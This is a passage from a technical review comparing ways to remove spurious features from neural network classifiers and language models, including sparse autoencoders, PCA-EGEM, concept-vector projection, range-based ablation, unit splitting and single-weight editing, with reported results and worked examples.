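### When equal proportions favour the features

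Joseph and colleagues also compared how many concepts they could make CLIP recognise by turning up one feature or neuron at a time. In the last layer, they sampled a quarter of each, about 12,000 features and 192 neurons. They could make CLIP recognise about 550 of 5,000 concepts using features and about 50 using neurons. The neurons did better per item tested, with roughly one concept for every four neurons and one for every 22 features.

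Both ways of counting are valid, but each put neurons at a disadvantage. Comparing equal numbers did so in the biography experiment because each neuron carried only a small part of the signal, and comparing equal proportions did so here because there were so few neurons. A dictionary with 64 times as many entries as the layer has units offers more things to control, which helps someone looking for a particular concept, but its size is little evidence of whether a typical entry is cleaner than a typical unit.

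A spurious feature can also span many dictionary entries. Text in an image can mislead CLIP, which may classify a picture of a dog with "tiger" written on it as a tiger. To suppress this effect, Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features from the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three sets of such images rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. They don't report the same experiment with neurons.

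### Newer comparisons

Work from 2026 uses the same tests, mainly to compare dictionary methods with one another. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography experiment on three language models with CircuitLasso, a method that fits a sparse linear classifier to dictionary features. CircuitLasso predicted profession about as accurately as SHIFT or slightly better, and its predictions matched gender near 50% of the time. The paper compares it with SHIFT, a linear probe, and classifiers trained on the biased and balanced data, but not with neuron pruning.

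*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to Waterbirds and reports an improvement of 11.0% over existing methods at removing the spurious correlation. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in the same layer and later ones instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. In the paper's tests, small sets of transcoder features also accounted for a model's predictions better than small sets of sparse autoencoder features. If the choice of dictionary matters this much, the results of Joseph and colleagues may understate what dictionary features can do, just as their choice of coordinates may understate what neurons can do.

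In *MIB*, a broader benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons (the model's original coordinates) for locating a variable inside a language model, such as an intermediate result that the model needs for its answer. Both did worse than distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn the directions that carry it. The benchmark tested locating variables, not removing spurious features, and the experimenter has to name the variable first. But in the biography skylines and the CLIP experiment, the researchers already had labels for the spurious feature and could have used them to fit a direction instead of choosing from a list of neurons or features.

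## Experiments with principal components and concept directions

Like sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and concept directions can provide axes that fit a network's features better than its units do. Principal component analysis finds axes from unlabelled activations, while a concept direction is computed for a single spurious feature from examples with and without it. Experiments with both show how much a change of basis achieves without a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary.

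### Keeping only what approved examples use

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who downloads a trained classifier and has only a small set of images to check it with. None of these images contains the spurious feature, so the classifier appears to work for the right reasons, and the user cannot rank units by their response to the feature. The paper's method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), instead shrinks whatever the network does not use on the images the user has approved.

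For each unit, EGEM takes the average squared activation E[a_i²] over the approved images and multiplies the unit's activation by

g_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ).

A unit that is inactive on the approved images gets a factor of zero, which prunes it, while a very active unit keeps almost all of its activation. λ sets the strength of the shrinking. The formula comes from balancing two goals: preserving each unit's contribution to the output on the approved images and making the classifier less sensitive to that unit.

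Linhardt and colleagues point out that pruning units this way removes a hidden flaw only if the flawed strategy and the approved one share no neurons. A unit that serves both is active on the approved images, so the method keeps it, along with its part of the spurious signal. Their second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore applies the same formula to principal components, which are axes at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the approved activations vary along them. It subtracts the average activation, shrinks each component and converts the result back to units.

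The earlier four-unit layer, with s = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the background and c = (0.4, −0.8, −0.2, 0.4) for the bird, shows the difference. Suppose the approved images vary only in the bird feature, whose strength has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Every unit carries some of the bird, so every unit is active. With λ = 0.16, shrinking each unit separately leaves 28% of the background's squared length and 49% of the bird's, and a smaller λ keeps more of both. The only principal component with any variance is c. Shrinking along components with the same λ leaves 74% of the bird's squared length and none of the background's, and a smaller λ keeps more of only the bird. If s and c overlapped, the part of s that lies along c would remain.

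### Where the unit version does as well

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions by adjusting each network on images without the artifact and then adding the artifact to every test image.

One test of EGEM used a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which 70% of the eights had a three-pixel mark in one corner. The original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when the mark was present. Both versions of EGEM kept accuracy on clean images within 4% of the original, and the mark caused almost no further loss.

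Using principal components helped on photographs. In a collection of skin lesion images, coloured patches appear beside some ordinary moles. Both versions made the classifier more robust to the patches than the other repairs tested, but only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on the altered images by more than ten percentage points. It did not lose accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, where a watermark and a web address appear on pictures of cartons, PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of three tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did better in the third, separating cartons from envelopes. A grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes had little effect on the original network, and no method improved accuracy when the frame was present.

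Linhardt and colleagues also tried different artifacts on the digits. The unit version worked for the small corner mark, but accuracy fell for every other artifact, while PCA-EGEM did well on all of them. To find out why, they measured how each artifact changed each layer's activations and divided the length of that change by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ratio is 1 if a single unit changes and 1/√k if k units change equally. It was highest for the corner mark, which supports their explanation that a few units represented it.

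This is a cleaner comparison than the dictionary experiments, because both versions use the same images, layers and formula. However, they differ in more than the basis, because the unit version shrinks activations towards zero and PCA-EGEM shrinks them towards their average, much as zero and mean ablation differ. This could explain some of PCA-EGEM's advantage. A unit version that also shrank activations towards their average would have tested this.

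### What the approved examples leave out

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues appended a fixed sentence about the reviewer's "unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews used to train DistilBERT, a small language model. The resulting classifier was right on 92.4% of ordinary reviews, but on only 50% when the sentence was added to every review. After PCA-EGEM, the figures were 90.1% and 88.8%.

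PCA-EGEM cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a useful one that the approved images lack. On CelebA, Linhardt and colleagues approved 200 images of each class in which the classifier had relied mainly on the hair. PCA-EGEM reduced the influence of shirt collars, which had counted as evidence against blond hair. The classifier then recognized more of the blond men, but fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred pictures. Linhardt and colleagues think the original classifier had relied on weaker cues such as make-up when the hair was hard to see.

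The user, who hasn't seen the artifact, must also choose how much shrinkage to apply. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest setting that keeps the loss of accuracy on clean data within a limit of 1 to 5%. With the 5% limit, PCA-EGEM lowered accuracy on the digits by about 4%, although a gentler setting would have removed the effect of the corner mark without lowering accuracy.

### Estimating a concept direction

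Someone who does have examples of the spurious feature can remove its direction and leave the rest of the layer alone. Let q be 1 for images with the feature and 0 for those without it. The fitted concept activation vector, called a pattern CAV, is

v = cov(h, q) / var(q).

Because q takes only two values, v equals the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. v must then be rescaled to length 1 before it is used for projection.

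The older method uses the weights of a linear classifier, which can point in a different direction from the feature. Suppose unit 1 carries the background plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). The background lies along (1, 0), and projecting out the classifier's direction leaves half of its squared length. The pattern CAV recovers (1, 0) because the average of unit 2 does not change with the background. Delzer and Bender found that pattern CAVs usually gave better corrections.

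Pattern CAVs still pick up any other feature that correlates with q, which is why the earlier Waterbirds estimate was s + 0.9c. Delzer and Bender use the usual remedy of taking all the examples from one class.

That remedy depends on the rarest images. In a class of 400 with a 98% correlation, only eight lack the usual background. Suppose the images in each group vary around their average with a total variance four times the squared length of s. The expected squared length of the error in the estimate is then 4 × (1/8 + 1/392), or about half the squared length of s. In a layer with many dimensions, nearly all of the error is at right angles to s, so projecting out the estimate leaves about 34% of the background. If 80 of the 400 images lacked the usual background, it would leave about 6%.

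### A timestamp, a white box and blond hair

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to correct the estimates after the fact. They fitted a CAV for each of the 40 attributes in CelebA and found that attributes that often occur together, such as beards and moustaches, had similar vectors. Their method adjusts all the vectors jointly to minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

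The first term measures how well the vectors fit the activations. The second term pushes the overlap between every pair of concept vectors towards zero. It uses CCᵀ, which contains these overlaps because the rows of C are the concept vectors scaled to length 1. An optional weight makes the penalty stronger for chosen pairs of vectors.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and on average they separated images with and without their concepts nearly as well as before. This average includes some trade-offs, since the vector for "pale skin" improved and the one for "young" got worse. If α is too large, the vectors become orthogonal but stop matching their concepts.

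To test ways of removing a spurious feature, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, then trained a VGG16, an older convolutional network, to recognise blond hair. They also put a white box in half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. They tested the network on clean images and on "attacked" images, which all had a timestamp.

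| Network | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Good | Poor |
| Projection with the ordinary CAV | Much worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |
| Projection with the orthogonal CAV | Good | Good |

The way they added the artifacts explains why the ordinary vector did so badly. If half the images showed blond people, 99% of those with a timestamp would be blond, compared with 38% of those without. The difference between the averages would be

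timestamp + 0.61 × blond hair + 0.4 × white box.

If these three directions had equal length and were at right angles, projecting out the mixture would leave 35% of the timestamp and remove 24% of the blond hair feature, which the classifier needs.

Erogullari and colleagues do not describe estimating the timestamp vector within a single class. Doing so would have removed the hair component without any penalty, but not the box, which appears with the timestamp in both classes. Their ordinary CAV may therefore be a weak baseline.

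Forcing the estimates apart is also a mistake if the network's true directions overlap. Suppose two features lie 60° apart. Projecting out the first one's true direction removes all of that feature and a quarter of the second. If orthogonalisation turns each estimate outwards by 15°, projecting out the first estimate leaves 7% of the first feature and removes 7% of the second. That may be a good trade-off, but the first feature is no longer completely removed. The penalty also protects only labelled concepts, which in this experiment were the 40 attributes, the box and the timestamp.

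### Projection against other repairs

Delzer and Bender compared projection with four other repairs when examples were scarce. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of nine datasets. Eight had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The spurious feature followed the label in both classes in the "symmetric" versions, while in the "asymmetric" versions one class had the feature in half its images and the other in 2%.

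Each of the five datasets pairs a target with a spurious feature: the brightness of a square with background brightness (Squares), smiling with the opacity of a watermark (Smiling), hair colour with gender (Blond), cancer in tissue samples with each hospital's colour cast (Camelyon17), and the growth stage of ovarian follicles with their size (Follicles). Follicles is larger and has a weaker, natural correlation.

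When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC, the projection method introduced earlier, they also fine-tuned the layers after the projection. RR-ClArC uses the same kind of vector, but instead of projecting, it fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to movement along the vector. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group, and Group DRO gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. CFKD adds artificial images to the training data.

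The table gives the original network's accuracy, averaged over the four groups, and the number of percentage points that each repair added to it.

| Dataset | Original (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
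| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

Projection improved the average on every dataset, by 10.6 points overall. The overall gains for the other methods were 4.2 points for DFR, 6.6 for Group DRO, 14.3 for RR-ClArC and 19.4 for CFKD. Projection worked well for the hospitals' colour casts, where worst-group accuracy in the symmetric version rose from 9.2% to 62.6%. It barely helped with gender in the symmetric Blond data, where worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2% to 38.8%, or one more correct image out of 165.

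Gender combines many visible features, including beards, hairstyles and make-up, and eight blond men are a poor sample of them. Delzer and Bender blame both the complexity of the feature and the shortage of examples. Having too few examples to estimate the CAV cannot be the whole explanation, because projection reached almost the same accuracy on both versions of Smiling, 65.9% and 65.6%. In the asymmetric version, one class has 200 training images with the spurious feature and 200 without it, which is enough for a much better CAV.

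RR-ClArC beat projection on eight of the nine datasets, which suggests that the vectors were often better than the projection results imply. However, Delzer and Bender fine-tuned for over 200 epochs in some RR-ClArC runs but for at most 25 after projection, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

CFKD's lead warrants more caution. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An image generator alters a picture until the classifier's prediction flips, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the picture joins the training data with its original label. The method needs a teacher but no labels for the spurious feature. In the comparison, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods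 lacked. Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD, so their test is not independent.

### Bad labels and two validation images

Those results were obtained with the true labels for the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the parts of the image that influenced the classifier. SpRAy gave no usable labels for gender, because it tended to group the images of blond and dark-haired people by background colour rather than gender.

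On the symmetric watermark data, SpRAy's labels were right for only 20% of the images it put in one minority group and 58% in the other. These errors lowered projection's accuracy slightly, from 65.9% to 64.6%, and RR-ClArC's from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the asymmetric tissue images, projection with SpRAy's labels reduced worst-group accuracy from the original network's 42.1% to 32.2%.

Other differences have little to do with labels. On asymmetric Squares, at least 98% of SpRAy's labels in every group were correct, yet the result for projection fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to model selection, because they had to choose the layer, the class and the type of CAV by accuracy on validation data with two images in each minority group. On asymmetric Blond, projecting after the first layer gave the best validation accuracy, but projecting after the sixth would have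 given the best test accuracy. Gaps of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

### When a single unit beats a direction

Delzer and Bender did not prune units, and neither did Erogullari and colleagues, so their results show how well projection works but not whether it works better than pruning. The direct evidence for a better basis comes from Linhardt and colleagues and from the supervised autoencoder that Darbinyan and colleagues trained on Waterbirds.

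Projection can remove a feature from shared units without switching those units off, but it does so for every class. Delzer and Bender note that this is a problem if the feature is spurious for one class but valid evidence for another.

Ranking units by their response to the background requires good examples, just as estimating a direction does, because both methods use the same examples. In the four-unit layer, correlated data give the estimate s + 0.9c = (1.16, −0.32, 0.22, 0.56). Ranking units by the size of these entries puts unit 4 second, although it carries only 4% of the background and 16% of the bird.

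But a poor estimate can harm projection more than it harms pruning. By the earlier calculations, projecting out the estimate s + 0.9c leaves 45% of the background and removes 45% of the bird, while pruning unit 1, which the same estimate ranks first, leaves 36% of the background and removes 16% of the bird.

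## Interventions on part of a unit

Pruning removes everything a unit does, and projection removes a feature for every class. Narrower methods alter a unit only when its activation falls within a certain range, separate the inputs that drive it, or change a single weight that reads from it. Each works only if the spurious and core features can be told apart where it intervenes. EGEM shrinks units rather than removing them, but it shrinks every feature in a unit by the same factor on every image.

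### Changing a unit only within a range

A unit that responds to several concepts may respond to each at a different strength. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded each unit's activations on texts about one concept and calculated their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their method, NeuronLens, sets the unit to zero when its activation is within 2.5σ of μ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

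They tested this on classification tasks with four news topics (AG-News), six emotions (Emotions) and 14 kinds of encyclopedia article (DBPedia-14). In each test they tried to make a language model fail on one category, the target, while still recognising the others. They chose the units with the largest average activations for the target, which made up half of a late layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They then zeroed these units either completely or only when their activations fell within the target's range.

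| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Target: whole unit | Target: range | Other categories: whole unit | Other categories: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

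Compared with zeroing whole units, using the range hardly weakened the effect on the target and always reduced the damage to the other categories. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text in general, rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when whole units were zeroed. In BERT, an older language model, neither method lowered accuracy on the target by more than 30 points or harmed accuracy on the other categories.

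The damage to Llama was still severe, because the ranges overlap. On Emotions, the ranges of two categories in a unit overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons, and by less than 25% in only 4%. In both GPT-2 and Llama, using ranges helped most on DBPedia-14, where low overlaps were most common, and least on Emotions, where they were rarest. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate the concepts in a unit.

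They also tried a gentler version that suppresses an activation completely at the centre of the range but keeps half of it at the edges. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes a similar rule that suppresses values strongly when they belong to one concept and weakly when several concepts share them.

The activations for each category followed a roughly bell-shaped curve in nearly every unit. This is only weak evidence that units store concepts in separate bands, because these units are coordinates of the residual stream. Any coordinate that sums many small contributions would tend to show such a curve, with a mean that shifts between categories.

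Haider and colleagues compared ranges with projection in a middle layer of Llama. Projecting out the difference between the average activation for one news topic and the average for the rest destroyed the model's ability to recognise any topic and raised its perplexity by more than 900. Intervening on ranges one standard deviation either side of the mean lowered scores on the other topics by 19 to 39 points and raised perplexity by less than one. The scale of the projection's damage suggests that it removed something the model needs for all text, not just a topic. Setting the component to its average instead of zero, as P-ClArC does, would have been a fairer test of the direction.

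### Ranges when two features are active together

Each text in these experiments belonged to only one category, so the tests show whether the method leaves *other inputs* unaffected. A photograph of a waterbird on water contains both the core feature (the bird) and the spurious one (the water), so the repair has to preserve the core feature of the *same input*.

In unit 1 of the earlier four-unit layer, the background adds 0.8 to the activation and the bird adds 0.4. In the earlier correlated data (half waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background), the activations for images with water have a mean of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.087, so the range is 0.96 to 1.40. With balanced data, it would be 0.5 to 1.5.

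| Image | Original activation | After zeroing the range from correlated data | After zeroing the range from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

With correlated data, the method leaves the full background signal in images of landbirds on water, where it misleads the classifier, and removes the bird signal from images of waterbirds on water. Balanced data fix the first problem but not the second. For a waterbird on water, the method sets the unit to zero, when it should subtract only the 0.8 that comes from the background and leave the 0.4 that comes from the bird. The unit also still responds to the background, because its activation for a waterbird is 0.4 on land and 0 on water.

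### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Two features that produce the same activation in a unit may reach it through different units in the layer below. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, found such routes by pruning all but the connections most important to a chosen unit. For one unit in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to it were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the original ones. They also separated the routes by which a single unit responded to terriers and to metal.

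Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned this idea into a method for splitting units. For a unit k, they take the 100 images that activate it most and estimate how much each unit i in the layer below contributed:

contribution of i = a_i × ∂a_k/∂a_i,

where a_i and a_k are the two activations. Each image now has a list of contributions. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups, usually two, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. In a ResNet-50, this separated a unit's responses to lipstick from its responses to wild boar. For a new image, the method calculates the contributions and assigns the image to the nearest group.

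To measure purity, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that had activated the unit and compared the crops using CLIP. The crops for a pure virtual unit should be close to one another in CLIP's activation space and far from those of the other virtual unit. By this measure, PURE separated images better than clustering by the activations of the unit's own layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, which they treated as the ideal.

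This measure covers only the strongest activations, and similarity as measured by CLIP may differ from similarity within the network. One unit seemed to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both dogs' ears and toy windmills, but CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups. Splitting produced a large improvement in only a few hundred of the ResNet-50's 2,048 units, which suggests that most were already fairly pure.

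PURE sorts images without changing the network, so its virtual units cannot be switched off directly. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the network to split its channels. One channel of their ResNet-50 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They made two copies of it and deleted the incoming connections in each copy that mainly served the other object. A third channel corrects for connections that both copies keep, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the channels they split, the copy for the object in the image had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation, and the other copy had −9% or −21%.

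Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, dispense with the third channel by dividing each incoming weight among the new subunits:

w = w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾ + …

The method assigns each connection that clearly serves one group of images to that group's subunit and divides the rest equally among the subunits. The subunits therefore add up exactly to the original unit before its nonlinearity.

There appears to be no published test of such a split on a classifier with a spurious feature. Dreyer and colleagues mention correcting models only as future work, and Hesse and colleagues measured activations without removing anything. The nearest test is by Bağcı and colleagues, who tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from a model's description of a photograph. At several levels of removal, acting on subunits preserved more of the other objects in the description than acting on whole units or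 on sparse autoencoder features. The photographs contained several objects, which makes this test more relevant than tests with one category per input. However, the intervention pushed the chosen subunits to strongly negative values instead of switching them off. Leaving an object out of a description also differs from making a classification independent of it.

### Splits when two features are active together

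If the background and the bird reach a unit through different lower units, splitting the unit's weights can separate their contributions even in a single image. One subunit would carry the background's 0.8 and the other the bird's 0.4, so switching off the first would leave the second intact. PURE's virtual units cannot do this because each image goes to only one of them.

But the method must first find the two routes. In this unit, the strongest activations come from images that contain both features, so the 100 images PURE uses could all show waterbirds on water. Their contributions would then form a single group that mixes background and bird. Hesse and colleagues instead compare classes and look for channels whose concepts rarely occur together. A spurious and a core feature occur together by definition, and both predict the same class, so comparing classes would not separate them either.

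DUNE has a better chance with backgrounds because it can examine patches of an image separately, and many patches contain only water. Examining patches would not help with a feature such as gender, which is not confined to a separate region of the image. None of these methods would work well if the lower units were themselves polysemantic, because the routes would overlap and each subunit would keep part of both features.

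### Editing one weight

A classifier's last layer multiplies each unit's activation by a weight for each class. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* changes only one of these weights per class and does not change the activations. Unlike projection, such an edit can target a feature in one class while another class still uses it.

To choose the weight, the method makes a copy of the network and trains only the copy's last layer to predict the spurious feature, such as the type of background. It then scores each connection by its activations and gradients, looking for one that is important for the spurious feature and as little involved as possible in anything else. The original classifier's weight w_j on the chosen unit becomes

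new weight = (1 − r)w_j − r(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1)/w_j,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the class's weights and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At r = 0 nothing changes. At r = 1 the plane that represents the class's score as a function of the activations is at right angles to its original position.

The spurious feature can still have an effect despite a right angle to the original plane. An example is an edit to the weight on unit 1 in the four-unit classifier with w = (1.2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6), in which background and bird each shift the score by 1.

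| Strength r | New weight | Effect of background | Effect of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.68 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.00 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, the background no longer affects the score, whether or not a waterbird is present, so joint activity is not an obstacle in a linear classifier. But the edit also weakens the bird signal, removing c_j/s_j points of bird effect (here 0.4/0.8) for each point of background effect. The method therefore requires a unit in which this ratio is small. Beyond r = 0.5, the background's effect reverses, and the classifier treats water as evidence against a waterbird.

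This may help explain the paper's warning that too much neutralisation makes another group the worst group. On MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs with different furniture and objects, accuracy for both animals rose at first as r increased. As r increased further, cats replaced dogs as the worst group, and eventually the classifier stopped working properly. The paper's explanation is that the new worst group relies more on the feature the edit removes.

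With a ResNet-50, the method raised worst-group accuracy on the standard datasets, from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. Its Waterbirds result was the best among the 11 methods compared, including some that used group labels for training. On CelebA several methods did better, and one that needed no group labels reached 88.1%. Average accuracy, calculated from the published gaps, fell by about five points on Waterbirds and six on CelebA.

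The best strengths were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, presumably percentages. The paper attributes the difference to gender, which it says is more entangled with other features than backgrounds are. But the strength r is a poor measure of entanglement, because its effect depends on the size of the weight. Under the formula, the weight changes sign once r exceeds w_j²/(‖w‖² + 1). One of a ResNet-50's 2,048 weights is unlikely to account for 13% of the total squared length, let alone 65%, so both edits probably made the weight negative. The chosen unit would then offset the background signal from the other units. This would explain how changing one weight can correct for a feature spread across a whole layer, which could not be done by pruning the same unit.

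According to the paper, the method needs no group labels. But the paper's rule for choosing r is to stop when average accuracy falls too far or a different group becomes the worst, and checking the second condition requires the accuracy for each group. A user without any images of waterbirds on land could not apply that rule.

The method also requires a connection that mostly serves the spurious feature. In one test, a network had learned only to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the edits were meant to make it fail on one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, which, according to the paper, may have no high-level features of its own because it shares them with 8.

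## Tests of how cleanly dictionary features separate correlated concepts

In the experiments on biographies and on CLIP, deleting dictionary features removed the spurious feature better than pruning units did, but this does not show that each dictionary feature carries only one concept. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, so training separates two concepts only if separate directions rebuild the activations better. When two concepts usually appear together, as a spurious and a core feature do, a direction that mixes them may rebuild the activations better.

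### The Spurious Correlation Removal test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It uses four pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the spurious feature, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the spurious feature. For professors and nurses, the test has four steps:

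1. Train a linear classifier to predict profession from one layer's activations, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second linear classifier to predict gender.
3. Rank the dictionary features by how much they contribute to the second classifier's output. A feature with activation a and direction d contributes a(v·d), where v is the classifier's weight vector.
4. Set the top n features to zero and measure the first classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on balanced data.

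The score compares this accuracy with two others:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased).

A_biased is the first classifier's accuracy before the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the correlation. A score of 1 means the removal recovered all the accuracy lost to the correlation, 0 means it recovered none, and a negative score means it lowered the classifier's accuracy.

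On the same scale, SHIFT would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma in the earlier results of Marks and colleagues, and pruning the top neurons would score 0.44 and −0.10. The comparison with SCR is loose because Marks and colleagues removed features from many layers, while SCR uses only one.

### How much accuracy removal recovers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on each of four public autoencoders. The two for Gemma-2-2B read the same layer but have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The other two have about 32,000 features each. The table gives the average scores.

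| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Removing two dictionary features recovered at most 13% of the lost accuracy, and no number of features recovered more than 41%. If one feature carried all of the gender signal and nothing else, removing it would bring the score close to 1. For the smaller Gemma dictionary, the score fell clearly after 50 features, presumably because lower-ranked features carry more of the profession and less of the gender.

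A classifier can get a middling SCR score even when little of the spurious feature remains. SCR measures only how well the classifier predicts the profession, so it doesn't distinguish between remaining gender information and accidental damage to other information the classifier needs. For example, the feature skyline for Gemma nearly ended the classifier's reliance on gender but probably left it favouring one profession, and it would score just 0.48 on the SCR scale.

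Karvonen and colleagues also compared seven types of autoencoder trained on the same data. On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 features, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best SCR scores and basic ReLU autoencoders had the worst. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activations several times, first with a small part of its dictionary, then with increasingly large parts. This pushes general concepts into the first part and leaves details to the rest. Matryoshka autoencoders showed no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to that model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions.

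For most other types, a larger dictionary gave a lower score for the same number of removed features. Chanin's results for the two Gemma dictionaries fit this pattern up to 50 features. At 100 features the larger dictionary caught up, which suggests that it spreads gender over more features. But its best score was still lower than the smaller dictionary's, so spreading probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

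In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tried to improve an autoencoder's features by constraining how it is trained. The encoder measures a feature along one vector, e, and the decoder writes it along another, d. Aligned training requires e·d = 1, so that once a feature is active, each increase in its strength raises the coefficient by the same amount. An oblique projection needs the same condition to remove a feature completely. With 65,000 features, aligned training improved SCR scores on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training did slightly better with up to about 110 features active at a time, and aligned training did better with more. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an autoencoder must be more selective, but their Gemma results point the other way, because an autoencoder with more active features is less selective.

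### Why correlated concepts end up in one direction

Researchers training a sparse autoencoder choose, directly or through a penalty, how many dictionary features are active on a typical input. They usually treat this choice as a trade-off between simplicity and accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong choice can also change what the features represent.

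They built artificial activations from 50 features with mutually orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some features tended to occur together, and others tended to exclude each other. On average, 11 of the 50 were active at a time. They then trained autoencoders with different limits on the average number of active dictionary features.

| Average number allowed | What the dictionary learned |
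|---|---|
| 5 | Mixtures of correlated features in every entry, with the most frequent features worst affected |
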